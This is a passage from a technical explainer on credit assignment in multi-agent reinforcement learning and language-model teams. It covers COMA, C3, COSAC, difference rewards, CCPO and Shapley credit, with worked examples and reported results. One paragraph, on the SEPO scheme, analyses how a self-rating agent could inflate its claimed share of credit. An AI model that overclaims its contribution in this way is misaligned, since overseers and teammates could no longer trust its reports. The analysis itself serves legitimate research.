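Papoudakis and colleagues report that COMA's counterfactual advantages varied widely. They suspect that a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions needs more frequent rewards than a task like the warehouse provides, where robots earn nothing until they complete a delivery. COMA's critic has few outputs, but it still has to learn how every combination of actions affects the reward.

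Errors in this critic can also change what an agent learns, because both terms of COMA's advantage are predictions rather than observed rewards. Suppose A in the example now works 95% of the time, so B's work raises the team's chance of success by only 5 percentage points. If the critic overrates B's idling by 6 points relative to working, the predicted benefit of work becomes −1 point and B learns to idle. Collecting more episodes for the policy update doesn't help unless the critic also improves. A critic used only to supply a valid baseline can't cause this reversal.

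The signal also shrinks as a policy becomes deterministic. Suppose B idles 99% of the time in a situation where its work would raise the team reward from 0 to 1. The baseline is 0.01, so idling gets −0.01 and working gets +0.99. B therefore gets almost no correction in 99 of 100 attempts. Foerster and colleagues present this as a strength, because it made training more stable than a state-only critic did.

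That stability is a problem for an idle agent, though COMA is only part of the cause. The average update is equally small with every correct baseline, because the agent hardly ever tries the better action. COMA adds another difficulty because its critic learns from actions that agents actually took, so it has the least data on what B's work would achieve when B has almost stopped working. Foerster and colleagues forced some exploration by reserving part of the probability for random actions, but they reduced that part from 50% to 2% over the first 750 training episodes.

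### C3: re-running a team of language models

A language model's action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to sum over them all. The trainer can only sample a few alternatives, then either predict each one's outcome or run the team again with it.

Most language-model teams also act in sequence. As with the coder and tester discussed earlier, the later agents reply to what this agent wrote, so the trainer can't keep their actions fixed. The sensible comparison keeps everything written before the agent's turn and lets the later agents respond to the new message. The advantage is then

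A = E[R | h, a] − E[R | h]

where h is what the agent had read and a is the message it wrote.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with a method called C3. The trainer runs the team and records everything it writes, then returns to the text before a chosen message and samples several alternative messages from the same agent. For each alternative, the later agents finish the task one or more times, and the trainer averages the final rewards. An alternative's advantage is its average reward minus the mean for the other alternatives, a leave-one-out baseline. AT-GRPO, described in the previous section, also compares replies to the same prompt, but it scores them by the reward at that turn rather than the final reward.

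In the main experiment, a "Reasoner" wrote a plan and an "Actor" wrote the answer. For each problem, the trainer sampled two plans and four answers to each. With some invented results, the signals would be:

| Plan | Correct answers | Signal for the plan | Signal for each correct answer | Signal for each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

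If the plans were empty and the Actor solved half the problems anyway, the signal for a plan would average zero. On a single problem, however, it would have a standard deviation of about 0.35, since four answers are a small sample. Chen and colleagues derive the variance of this noise as

σ² · n² / (B · (n − 1))

where n is the number of alternatives, B the total number of runs at that decision, and σ² the variance of the reward once the message is fixed. The number of agents doesn't appear. In six workflows of two to ten decisions, the measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times this value.

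Larger teams can still be harder to train, because one message may matter less. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages the same way. The rank correlation was 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. That agent should get near-zero credit on average, but each estimate of its credit is almost entirely noise.

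#### How much better is running than predicting?

Chen and colleagues also trained a critic to predict the value of each plan, using 400 decisions with 16 runs each. On new decisions, they compared its rankings with those from 16 fresh runs per alternative and found a rank correlation of 0.29. C3 reached 0.69 with four runs per alternative, close to the 0.73 correlation between two independent sets of 16 runs. The critic still fell short of C3 when trained on up to four times as much data.

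This is direct evidence that a critic can evaluate individual messages poorly. But the critic was a small text encoder, and a stronger model might do better. The critic also used no extra runs on the new decisions, while C3 ran each alternative four times.

In training, C3 did better than multi-agent PPO and MAGRPO, the method of Liu and colleagues that gives every agent the whole rollout's advantage. The size of the gain depended heavily on how long the messages could be:

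| Method | MATH500, 512-token limit | MATH500, 2,048-token limit | AMC23, 2,048-token limit | Training tokens, 2,048-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 88.5% | 75.8% | – |
| Multi-agent PPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 81.1% | 120 million |

(The 2,048-token scores for MAGRPO come from step 250, before its training collapsed.)

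C3 led MAGRPO on MATH500 by 8.3 points with the shorter limit, a result that held across five training runs, but by only half a point with the longer limit. Much of the larger gain may therefore reflect better answers within a tight limit rather than better mathematics. The comparison with multi-agent PPO is also complicated because that implementation divided each message's signal by its length and C3 didn't. The scores measure the whole team, so they don't show whether C3 made the Reasoner's plans more useful.

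### When a re-run is exact, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues call C3's credit "exact", by which they mean that the only error left is sampling noise. This holds if the recorded prefix contains everything that affects what happens next. They distinguish these cases:

- **Recorded.** The log holds every message, tool result, memory entry and routing decision, and the trainer restores them all. A re-run then has the same distribution of outcomes as the original situation.
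- **Resampled.** Something random, such as a tool's output, gets a fresh draw from the same distribution. The estimate stays correct on average but becomes noisier.
- **Hidden.** Something outside the log affects the outcome, such as a database that the first run altered. The guarantee no longer applies.

Chen and colleagues recommend treating a system as hidden unless its developer can show that it belongs to one of the other cases. The condition is easy for their own teams to meet because they solved mathematics problems using text alone. To meet it, a coding agent would need a snapshot of its files and running processes, along with the conversation.

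An exact re-run also can't evaluate work the agent never tries. If an agent writes "I agree" 95% of the time, two sampled alternatives are both "I agree" in 90% of cases, and four are all "I agree" in 81%. In those cases, the comparison contains only noise. COMA's critic can estimate what an untried action would be worth, while C3 can evaluate useful work only when the agent happens to produce some. If an agent has nearly stopped contributing, the trainer may first have to change the prompt or add examples so that useful messages appear among the samples.

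The number of messages to generate depends on how many agents act after the one being evaluated. With four alternatives and four continuations of each, evaluating the first agent in a four-agent chain takes 4 alternative messages and 48 later ones. Evaluating all four agents takes 112 messages (the last agent's answers need no continuation), equivalent to 28 complete runs. In a ten-agent chain, the total is 760 messages, or 76 complete runs.

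Sharing runs between agents reduces this. In the two-agent experiment, the eight answers provided the signal for both the plans and the answers. The trainer generated ten messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs, so C3 used fewer training tokens than its competitors.

### COSAC: predicting the reward of unscored continuations

Re-running a team can also take a lot of work because someone has to score each new result. COSAC, a method by Deshmukh and colleagues, estimates the same advantage as C3 without additional scoring. It fits a simple reward model to a batch of ordinary team rollouts, in which each agent's action adds a fixed amount to the team reward. For each agent, it then samples continuations from the current policies and uses the reward model to predict their scores. The agents update in the order they act, so when each one updates, the later agents' policies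 still match the ones that produced the batch.

The continuations matter because an agent can contribute entirely through its teammates. Suppose a planner and a coder share a reward that depends only on the coder's program, with 0.6 for a careful program and 0.2 for a hasty one. The coder writes a careful program 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 30% of the time after a vague one, so the expected reward is 0.52 after a detailed plan and 0.32 after a vague one. If the planner writes each kind half the time, its advantage is +0.10 for a detailed plan and −0.10 for a vague one. A method that kept the coder's program fixed would give the planner zero in both cases, as if it were idle.

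COSAC's main weakness is its reward model. Deshmukh and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents score 1 if their choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. The second agent sees the first agent's choice, so its best move depends on that choice, but an additive model gives each move the same value whatever the first agent chose. COSAC learned less well than MAGRPO in this game, with a regret (the reward lost during training relative to the best possible) of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly with team size.

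Larger simulated teams show what COSAC does well. With 16 agents and an additive reward, the mean squared error of its credit estimates was about a thirtieth of MAGRPO's and half of C3's. The effect on learning was smaller. Averaged over additive and non-additive rewards, and with the same number of reward evaluations for every method, the regrets were:

| Method | 2 agents | 6 agents | 10 agents |
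| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAGRPO | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| C3 | 0.244 | 0.263 | 0.273 |
| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.102 |

A shared signal was thus slightly better for two agents, and COSAC cut regret by 18% for ten.

The language-model experiments were small. In one, four agents answered science questions in turn, and Deshmukh and colleagues trained them separately on each of ten questions. When the reward depended on the whole team agreeing on the right answer, the average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC, 0.66 with MAGRPO and 0.56 with C3. When the reward depended on individual correctness, MAGRPO finished with a slightly higher reward than COSAC (0.92 versus 0.90).

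In the other, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short Python programs. COSAC's regret was 61% lower than MAGRPO's, but the difference in average reward was of borderline significance (p = 0.051), and a single task accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, COSAC's regret was 24% lower, with four wins, two ties and four losses. Both methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC's benefit was mostly faster learning.

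To apply its reward model to text, COSAC converts each message to a numerical summary and sorts similar messages into groups. Messages in the same group get the same predicted value. A correct program and one with a small but fatal bug may well be put in the same group, and then the model can't give them different credit.

C3 did worst in the simulated and science-question tests, although it did best in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Deshmukh and colleagues count a separate set of scored re-runs for every agent, which leaves C3 with fewer updates for a fixed amount of scoring, whereas Chen and colleagues shared the runs between two agents. Scoring was also quick in Chen and colleagues' tasks, where it meant comparing a final answer with the correct one. COSAC should have the greatest advantage where scoring requires a slow test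 suite, a large judge model or a physical robot. It saves less where generating text takes most of the time or compute, because it still has to generate the continuations that it doesn't score.

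## Difference rewards: the team with and without an agent

A counterfactual baseline compares an agent with its own usual behaviour. An agent that always does excellent work therefore gets a signal of zero, and so does one that always does nothing. A difference reward tells these two agents apart by comparing the team's result with what the team would have earned without the agent:

Dᵢ = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

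The first term is the reward the team actually got. In the second, cᵢ replaces the agent's action and the teammates' actions stay the same. This replacement can represent the agent's absence or a default action such as waiting.

Wolpert and Tumer described the idea in 1999 in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it measures how the team's reward would have changed if the agent "had never existed".

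### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, set two requirements for the signal an agent learns from. One is alignment, which means that any change of action that raises the agent's signal must also raise the team's reward. A difference reward is aligned for any cᵢ because the subtracted term, like a counterfactual baseline, doesn't depend on the agent's own action, aᵢ.

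The other is learnability. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, describe it as whether agents can "readily see how their behavior affects their utility". Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, define it as a signal-to-noise ratio. In simplified form, for a signal U and two possible actions a and a′, it is

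|E[U | a] − E[U | a′]| / √Var(U | own action)

where the variance comes from everything except the agent's own action. In the four-agent game, the team total has a learnability of 1/0.87, or about 1.15. With a hundred agents it is 1/5, or 0.2. A difference reward has no noise from teammates in that game, however many there are.

Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options, which align an employee's interests with the company's. In a large company, though, individual employees struggle to see how their work affects the share price.

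In one of Tumer and Wolpert's tests, 100 agents each decided whether to include an imprecise device in a set, so that the devices' errors would cancel out. Agents that learned from the team reward had trouble learning at all. Aristocrat utility, which subtracts the team reward averaged over the agent's possible actions, did best. With 1,000 agents, it beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty. As the number of devices grew, agents using the difference reward with a fixed default action improved only about as much as agents choosing at random, so the choice of cᵢ can matter a great deal.

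### What an idle agent earns

If three agents solve a problem and the fourth writes "I agree", the fourth agent's difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0, because the team scores 1 with or without it. Under a team reward with a baseline of 0.6, the same agent would receive 1 − 0.6 = +0.4.

In the earlier example, the team earns 1 if at least one of agents A and B works, and A works 60% of the time and B 30%. If idling is the default action, B's difference reward is 1 when B works and A idles, and 0 otherwise. A idles 40% of the time, so B averages 0.4 for working and 0 for idling. No attempt reinforces or penalises B's idling. The gap of 0.4 is the same as under the team reward and the counterfactual baseline, because all three signals have the same average update.

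B's update is noisiest with the raw team reward, where its variance is 0.178. The variance falls to 0.052 with the difference reward and 0.024 with the counterfactual baseline. But if B learns to work every time, its counterfactual advantage falls to zero, while its difference reward still averages 0.4. An auditor who wants to know what B contributes would therefore learn more from the difference reward.

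The designer has to calculate the difference from the team's reward. If agents in the public goods game are instead trained on their own rewards, subtracting the counterfactual term only helps each agent learn more quickly to keep its unit, as shown earlier.

### Choosing what replaces the agent

In the four-agent game with the team total as the reward, there are several reasonable replacements:

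| Without the agent, the team has | Signal for contributing | Signal for keeping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent that keeps its unit | 1 | 0 |
| An agent that contributes its unit | 0 | −1 |
| Three agents and three units | 2 | 1 |

Contributing always earns 1 more than keeping, so the agent has the same goal under every replacement. But the rule that an agent whose absence changes nothing earns nothing holds only in the first row. In the last row, an agent that keeps its unit still earns 1, because deleting the agent also deletes the unit it owned. This positive reward makes keeping more likely each time the agent samples it. These are the same signals as in the bandit with a baseline of −1, where some training runs got stuck on the worse option.

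Wolpert and Tumer tested different replacements in a game about visiting a bar. In its simplest version, each player picks one of seven nights a week, and a night with x visitors is worth x · e^(−x/c) to the group, where c sets how many visitors are ideal. If c is 3, the third visitor raises the night's value by 0.08 and the fourth lowers it by 0.05. These changes are the visitors' difference rewards if the default is staying at home, and computing them requires only that night's attendance.

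With this default, the group's result quickly became quite good. Replacing the player with an "average" one, who makes a seventh of a visit every night, led to the best possible result. Replacing the player with one who attends every night worked badly, except in versions where players did attend most nights. All three signals are aligned, so the differences come from noise. The designer only needs to be able to score the replacement, so it doesn't matter that no player can make a seventh of a visit.

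Language-model outputs have no obvious average. Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways to handle this. "Retention" keeps the agent in the team and averages over what it might have written, as a counterfactual baseline does. "Removal" deletes the agent and runs the smaller team. Retention works in every system, but removal works only if the team can still run without the agent. Removal is also guaranteed to give a valid signal only if it starts from the full team. If three agents work together, comparing a team of two with a team of one measures what an agent adds to a single partner, rather than to the other two agents it will be deployed with.

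A designer can also subtract from the team's reward a model's prediction of what the others would have earned without the agent. As long as the model doesn't read the agent's output, errors in the prediction only add noise to training. But when the difference is used to measure the agent's contribution, the measurement is off by the full error. If the prediction is 0.1 too low, an idle agent seems to contribute 0.1.

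### Dr.Reinforce

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) combined difference rewards with policy gradients in a method called Dr.Reinforce. Like COMA, Dr.Reinforce subtracts the average over the agent's own policy, which avoids having to choose a default action. COMA applies this to a critic that predicts the total reward from a given point on, and the critic's training targets shift as the critic and the policies change. Dr.Reinforce instead applies it to the reward of each single step and adds up the differences over the rest of the episode. If the reward function is unknown, a version called Dr.ReinforceR fits a network to the observed rewards, which is an ordinary regression problem.

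Castellini and colleagues tested both versions on a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of each method. In one task, rovers had to spread out over landmarks. Dr.Reinforce, which used the exact reward function, learned good policies at every team size. Dr.ReinforceR, which used a learned one, beat COMA every time but did worse than Dr.Reinforce in larger teams, where its network generalised poorly to actions the agents rarely took. In the other task, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Dr.ReinforceR did nearly as well as Dr.Reinforce, while COMA did worse than independent learners with five or eight predators. They tuned the learning rates with three agents only, which may explain some of the other methods' trouble in larger teams.

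These results were good evidence at the time that rewards are easier to learn than long-run values, but the theory has a gap. Castellini and colleagues claim, both in the original paper and in the 2022 journal version, that their subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. Their proof treats the subtracted terms for later steps as independent of the agent's current action, but that action affects which situations come later.

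Suppose an agent can fetch a key in step 1 for no immediate reward. In step 2, the team earns 1 if it has the key, whatever the agent does in that step. The agent's difference reward is 0 in step 1. In step 2, it is 1 − 1 = 0 with the key and 0 − 0 = 0 without it. The agent therefore gets no credit for fetching the key, although the team's whole reward depends on it. COMA would credit the agent correctly if its critic were accurate, because the critic's prediction in step 1 includes the later reward.

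This problem probably affected the rovers less, because a step towards a landmark raises the reward at once. In a team of language models, planning and research usually raise the reward only later, so computing difference rewards at each step could make a useful planner look idle.

An exact comparison would require restarting the whole system from the point where the agent was removed. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert notes that this often takes a lot of resources, and looks for signals that don't require a restart.

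### When removal gives the wrong answer

#### Redundant agents

Suppose two agents both solve every problem, and one solution is enough for a reward of 1. Removing either agent leaves the reward unchanged, so each has a difference reward of 0, even though removing both would reduce the team's reward to 0. If the team needs both agents, each has a difference reward of 1, and the two add up to twice the team's reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that once agents interact, no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. The Shapley value is designed to divide the credit between such agents.

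The zeros are less harmful in training than they look. If each agent's work lowers the team's reward by 0.01, both agents start to idle a little. Once A idles more than 1% of the time, B's work adds more to the team's reward on average than it takes away, and B's signal for working turns positive. With small updates, one agent will probably end up working while the other idles, but large updates could make both stop working before either signal recovers.

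More redundancy also makes useful signals rarer. If every agent works half the time and any one of them can solve the problem alone, an agent's work matters only when all the others idle. That happens in half the attempts with two agents, one in eight with four, and about one in 500 with ten.

#### Pipelines

In a chain where one agent plans, another writes code and a third submits it, deleting the last agent leaves nothing to score. The designer could count the coder's draft as the submission, but then the difference reward depends on that decision as well as on the deleted agent.

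Even if the pipeline still runs without the planner, a coder that has always received a plan may do badly because it has never seen a prompt without one. Suppose the team succeeds 70% of the time, the same coder without a plan 40%, and a coder trained to work alone 70%. The planner's difference reward is 0.30, although a team designed without a planner would do equally well. The 0.30 is therefore a misleading measure of whether the team needs a planner, but it doesn't distort the training update, since the 40% doesn't depend on what the planner wrote.

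#### Fixed transcripts

The simplest way to remove an agent is to delete its messages from the log and score what remains. This works if the agents acted at the same time, because the others' outputs would have been the same without it. In a sequential team, later agents have already read the deleted messages. If the coder's program still contains the planner's ideas, deleting the planner's messages doesn't change the score and the planner gets no credit, as in the example with careful and hasty programs in the previous section.

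A fixed transcript can also give too much credit. Suppose one agent writes a helper function and the next agent writes a main function that calls it. If the designer deletes the helper, the program crashes, so the first agent seems to have contributed the whole reward of 1. But without a helper, the second agent would have written a different main function, which might pass 60% of the time. The first agent's real contribution is then 0.4. To measure this, the designer has to rerun the later agents without the helper.

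### CCPO: a Thinker and a Solver

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduces CCPO, a method that does let the later agent write again. A "Thinker" writes out its reasoning about a math problem, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the trainer samples four joint attempts, then has the Solver answer four more times from the problem alone. The Thinker's raw credit is the score of a joint attempt minus the score of a solo attempt. The solo attempts raise the number of messages per problem from 8 to 12.

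The solo answers don't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so they are a valid baseline. The Solver has no such baseline, because a team without a Solver produces no answer. It instead learns from a mixture of the joint and solo scores, in which the joint score counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful on average.

The next step in the published formulas works against the comparison. Like GRPO, CCPO subtracts the average of the four credits from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all four joint attempts succeed, and so do three of the four solo attempts. The Thinker's credits are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so three of its messages get signals of about −0.6 and the fourth gets +1.7. But the fourth message had nothing to do with the failed solo attempt that the formulas paired it with. With a shared reward, all four signals would have been zero.

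This noise cancels over many attempts. On any one problem with right-or-wrong scoring, the Thinker's remaining signal points in the same direction as a group-relative shared reward. CCPO also passes the credits through a function that limits extreme values, which changes how much each problem counts but not which messages it favours. Any advantage over a shared reward must therefore come mainly from how much each problem counts or from the Solver's mixed signal. Averaging the four solo scores first wouldn't help, since subtracting the group mean would then remove them.

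These are the accuracies after training with GRPO, in percent, first with a shared reward and then with CCPO:

| Model for both agents | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | MinervaMath | AIME25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 | – |
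| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3 base, 4 billion | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 | 13.3 → 6.7 |

CCPO was better in 13 of 18 comparisons, including all four on MATH500. But each result comes from a single training run, and the gains on MATH500 are 5 to 11 problems out of 500. AMC23, where the results swung widely, has 40 problems. The comparison also doesn't adjust for CCPO's extra computation.

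The advantage nearly disappeared with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with whole responses instead of single tokens. Across two models and one mixed pair, CCPO scored higher in seven comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. With OLMo 3, it lowered the MATH500 score from 87.0% to 84.4%. The paper suggests that a shared reward remains competitive, especially when the Solver can already answer many questions alone.

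The same paper tests a second scheme, SEPO, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent with a higher share of the ratings gets a somewhat larger reward after a success and a somewhat larger penalty after a failure. If training also reinforces the ratings, the scheme could encourage an idle agent to claim credit. Raising its share by 0.3 adds 0.06 to its reward after a success and subtracts 0.06 after a failure, so claiming credit increases its average reward whenever the team succeeds more than half the time.

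#### Did CCPO reduce free riding?

The paper argues that CCPO discourages free riding, but it infers this from accuracy and from the design of the credit. It includes one direct test of contribution, in which the trained Solver answers without the Thinker:

| Model | Full team, CCPO | Solver alone, CCPO | Full team, shared reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61.0 | 56.4 | 60.0 |
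| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 53.4 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.6 | 76.0 | 75.4 |

The Thinker added 4.6 percentage points on MATH500 in the smallest model, but only 1.4 and 1.6 in the two larger ones. No one has run this test on the teams trained with a shared reward, so we don't know whether their Thinkers contributed less.

In the two larger models, the Solver alone did slightly better than the full team trained with a shared reward. That fits the Solver's mixed signal, which can reward it for answering well without help. A Solver that works better alone is useful, but it makes the Thinker more redundant.

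### How noisy is a removal estimate?

CCPO has to generate and score extra answers to find out what the team would do without an agent. Ben-Gal and Tong try to estimate this from ordinary training data in routed systems, where each agent proposes an answer and a router deploys one. Their agents are copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. The tasks come from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and only the deployed answer gets a score during training.

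An agent's contribution is the router's expected reward with all the answers minus its expected reward with that agent's answer removed. Computing this exactly would require scores for the answers the router didn't deploy. Ben-Gal and Tong predict those scores with a model and correct the predictions whenever a real score comes in. Since the router rarely picks some agents, the method divides each correction by the probability that the router would pick that agent. This makes the estimate right on average, but it can be extremely noisy.

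Suppose the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.9 and agents 2 and 3 with probability 0.05 each. It deploys agent 3's answer, which scores 1 where the model had predicted 0.5. Dividing the error of 0.5 by agent 3's probability of 0.05 gives a correction of 10. With all the answers available, this correction has a weight of 0.05 in the expected reward, so it adds 0.5. Without agent 1, the router would pick agent 3 half the time, so the correction would have a weight of 0.5 and add 5. The correction therefore changes the estimate of agent 1's contribution by 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, although the true contribution can't be lower than −1.

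Ben-Gal and Tong measured noise as the mean squared update relative to the shared reward, so values below 1 are better:

| Signal | After 25 updates | After 150 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact contribution, with every answer scored | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Removal estimate | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The noise comes from dividing by probabilities that shrink as the router becomes more confident. Removing an agent isn't the cause, because the exact contribution is much less noisy than the shared reward.

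The hybrid signal omits the correction where the division causes problems and keeps it where the probabilities cancel. It also predicts an answer's score from the share of other answers to the same problem that agree with it. Averaged over all measurements, its noise was 0.73 times that of the shared reward. The hybrid signal gives the correct gradient but is no longer an unbiased estimate of the agent's contribution, so it is suitable for training but less suitable for auditing.

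The improvement is easily lost. The noise rose to 1.10 when the router's own learned model replaced the agreement score, and to 1.92 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A designer who adds the hybrid signal to a standard GRPO setup could therefore make training noisier.

#### Three agents and nine

Less noise didn't improve training in teams of three. Over seven runs of 500 updates, test accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid signal. These differences were well within the variation between runs. With so few agents, the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal.

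As a team grows, the shared reward becomes a noisier measure of each agent's contribution. In a team of nine where the router picks at random, a right answer from one agent raises the expected reward by only 1/9 compared with a wrong one. If the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting this difference by the two-standard-error rule takes about 160 right answers and 160 wrong ones from that agent.

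Ben-Gal and Tong therefore ran a second, pre-registered experiment with nine agents and a router that picked each with probability 1/9. Three agents stayed untrained, and the other six were three copies of each of two roles. In each role, one copy learned from the shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from the removal estimate. The copies started with the same weights and saw the same deployed answers and rewards, so luck affected them equally. Because the router picked every agent with the same probability, dividing by that probability could no longer cause extreme values, and for one role the removal estimate had 9% as much noise as the shared reward.

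These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, at the three learning rates chosen for the test:

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Removal estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy with the removal estimate beat the copy with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the highest rate, four of ten copies with the shared reward lost more than 5 points, while none with the removal estimate did. With each signal at its own best rate, the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more than the shared reward, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20. The removal estimate also beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

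The random router isolates the effect of noise. An agent's output can't change how often the router picks it or its competitors, so winner-take-all loses its usual bias. All three signals then have the same average update, and an agent that writes blanks loses the same expected reward under each. The experiment therefore shows that a less noisy signal can speed up learning in a larger team. It doesn't test whether difference rewards give agents better incentives than winner-take-all, because the random router makes those incentives equal. The nine agents also never read one another's work, so the experiment doesn't cover teams in which one agent could leave the work to another after seeing what it had done.

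## Shapley credit: averaging over smaller teams

A difference reward compares the full team with a team that lacks one agent, so two agents that both solve the same problem each get zero. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also accounts for smaller teams. The agents join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for how much it improves the result. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every order in which the agents could join.

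### The formula and an example

Let v(S) be the value of a group S, meaning the reward those agents would earn without the others. The empty group has a value of 0. In a team of N agents, agent i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i. The last term is what agent i adds to the group. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

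Suppose a coder working alone solves 30% of tasks. With a planner it solves 70%, with a tester 50%, and with both 90%. The planner and the tester can't solve anything without the coder.

| Joining order | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
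| Coder, tester, planner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The three Shapley values add up to 0.9, the full team's success rate. The difference rewards would be 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. They would add up to 1.5 because the planner and the coder would each get full credit for the tasks that need both.

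Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training language-model teams on Shapley credit. They list three properties that make it a fair way to divide a reward:

- **Symmetry.** Two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- **Dummy.** An agent that never changes any group's result gets zero. This covers the agent that only writes "I agree".
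- **Efficiency.** The credits add up to the team's reward.

Shapley also assumed additivity, which means that if the reward is the sum of two scores, an agent's credit is the sum of its credits for each score. The Shapley value is the only way of assigning credit that has all four properties.

Computing Shapley credit exactly takes a lot of work because it requires the value of every non-empty group of agents. A team of N agents has 2^N − 1 such groups, which is 7 for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Trainers can instead estimate the credit from a random sample of joining orders. In the example, the planner adds 0.4 in half of the orders and nothing in the other half, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 with one random order and 0.04 with 25. If the trainer has to run each smaller team to measure its value, random variation between runs adds more noise.

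### A shared fact and a joint product

Suppose two agents report the same fact, which is worth 1 to the team. Whichever agent joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Each has a difference reward of 0. The Shapley value is more informative for an auditor, since the team would lose 1 if both agents were removed.

A credit of 0.5 can be too high as a training signal. Suppose agent 1 always reports the fact, and agent 2 can either repeat it or stay silent. The team earns 1 either way, but if agent 2 repeats the fact, it earns 0.5 and cuts agent 1's credit from 1 to 0.5. This is exploitation in the sense used earlier, and a difference reward would give agent 2 nothing for it.

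Yang and colleagues write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no Shapley credit. Whether this is true depends on how the trainer evaluates the smaller teams. In their proposal, the remaining agents write new messages after the point where an absent agent would first have spoken. Without the agent that found the fact, an agent that only copied it would have nothing to copy, so it would get no credit. Two agents that each found the fact on their own would still get half each.

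Shapley credit can also reward effort too little. Suppose two workers together make a product worth 4, and neither can make anything alone. Extra effort by one worker would raise the product's value by 2, to 6, and cost that worker 1.5, so the effort is worthwhile for the team.

| | Worker's credit without the effort | Worker's credit with the effort | Gain after paying for the effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
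| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Difference reward | 4 | 6 | +0.5 |

Since neither worker can produce anything alone, the Shapley value splits the product equally. A worker gets credit for only half of the extra 2 and does better by shirking. The difference reward compares the whole product with nothing, so the worker gets credit for all of the extra 2.

It doesn't help to subtract the cost from the team's reward before computing the Shapley values. The worker alone would then be worth −1.5 when making the effort, because the effort would produce nothing. Its Shapley value would fall from 2 to 1.5, so shirking would still pay. Yang and colleagues say that Shapley allocation leaves no room for free riding, but this example shows otherwise. (Their paper is a theoretical proposal and includes no experiments.)

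### Holmstrom's theorem

The worker's problem is a case of a well-known result in economics. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied free riding in teams that divide their output among their members. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes, gives the theorem with a full proof. It makes these assumptions:

- There are at least two agents. Each can vary its effort continuously, and more effort costs it more.
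- Each agent wants to maximise its pay minus the cost of its effort.
- More effort by any agent raises the team's output, and the returns to effort don't increase.
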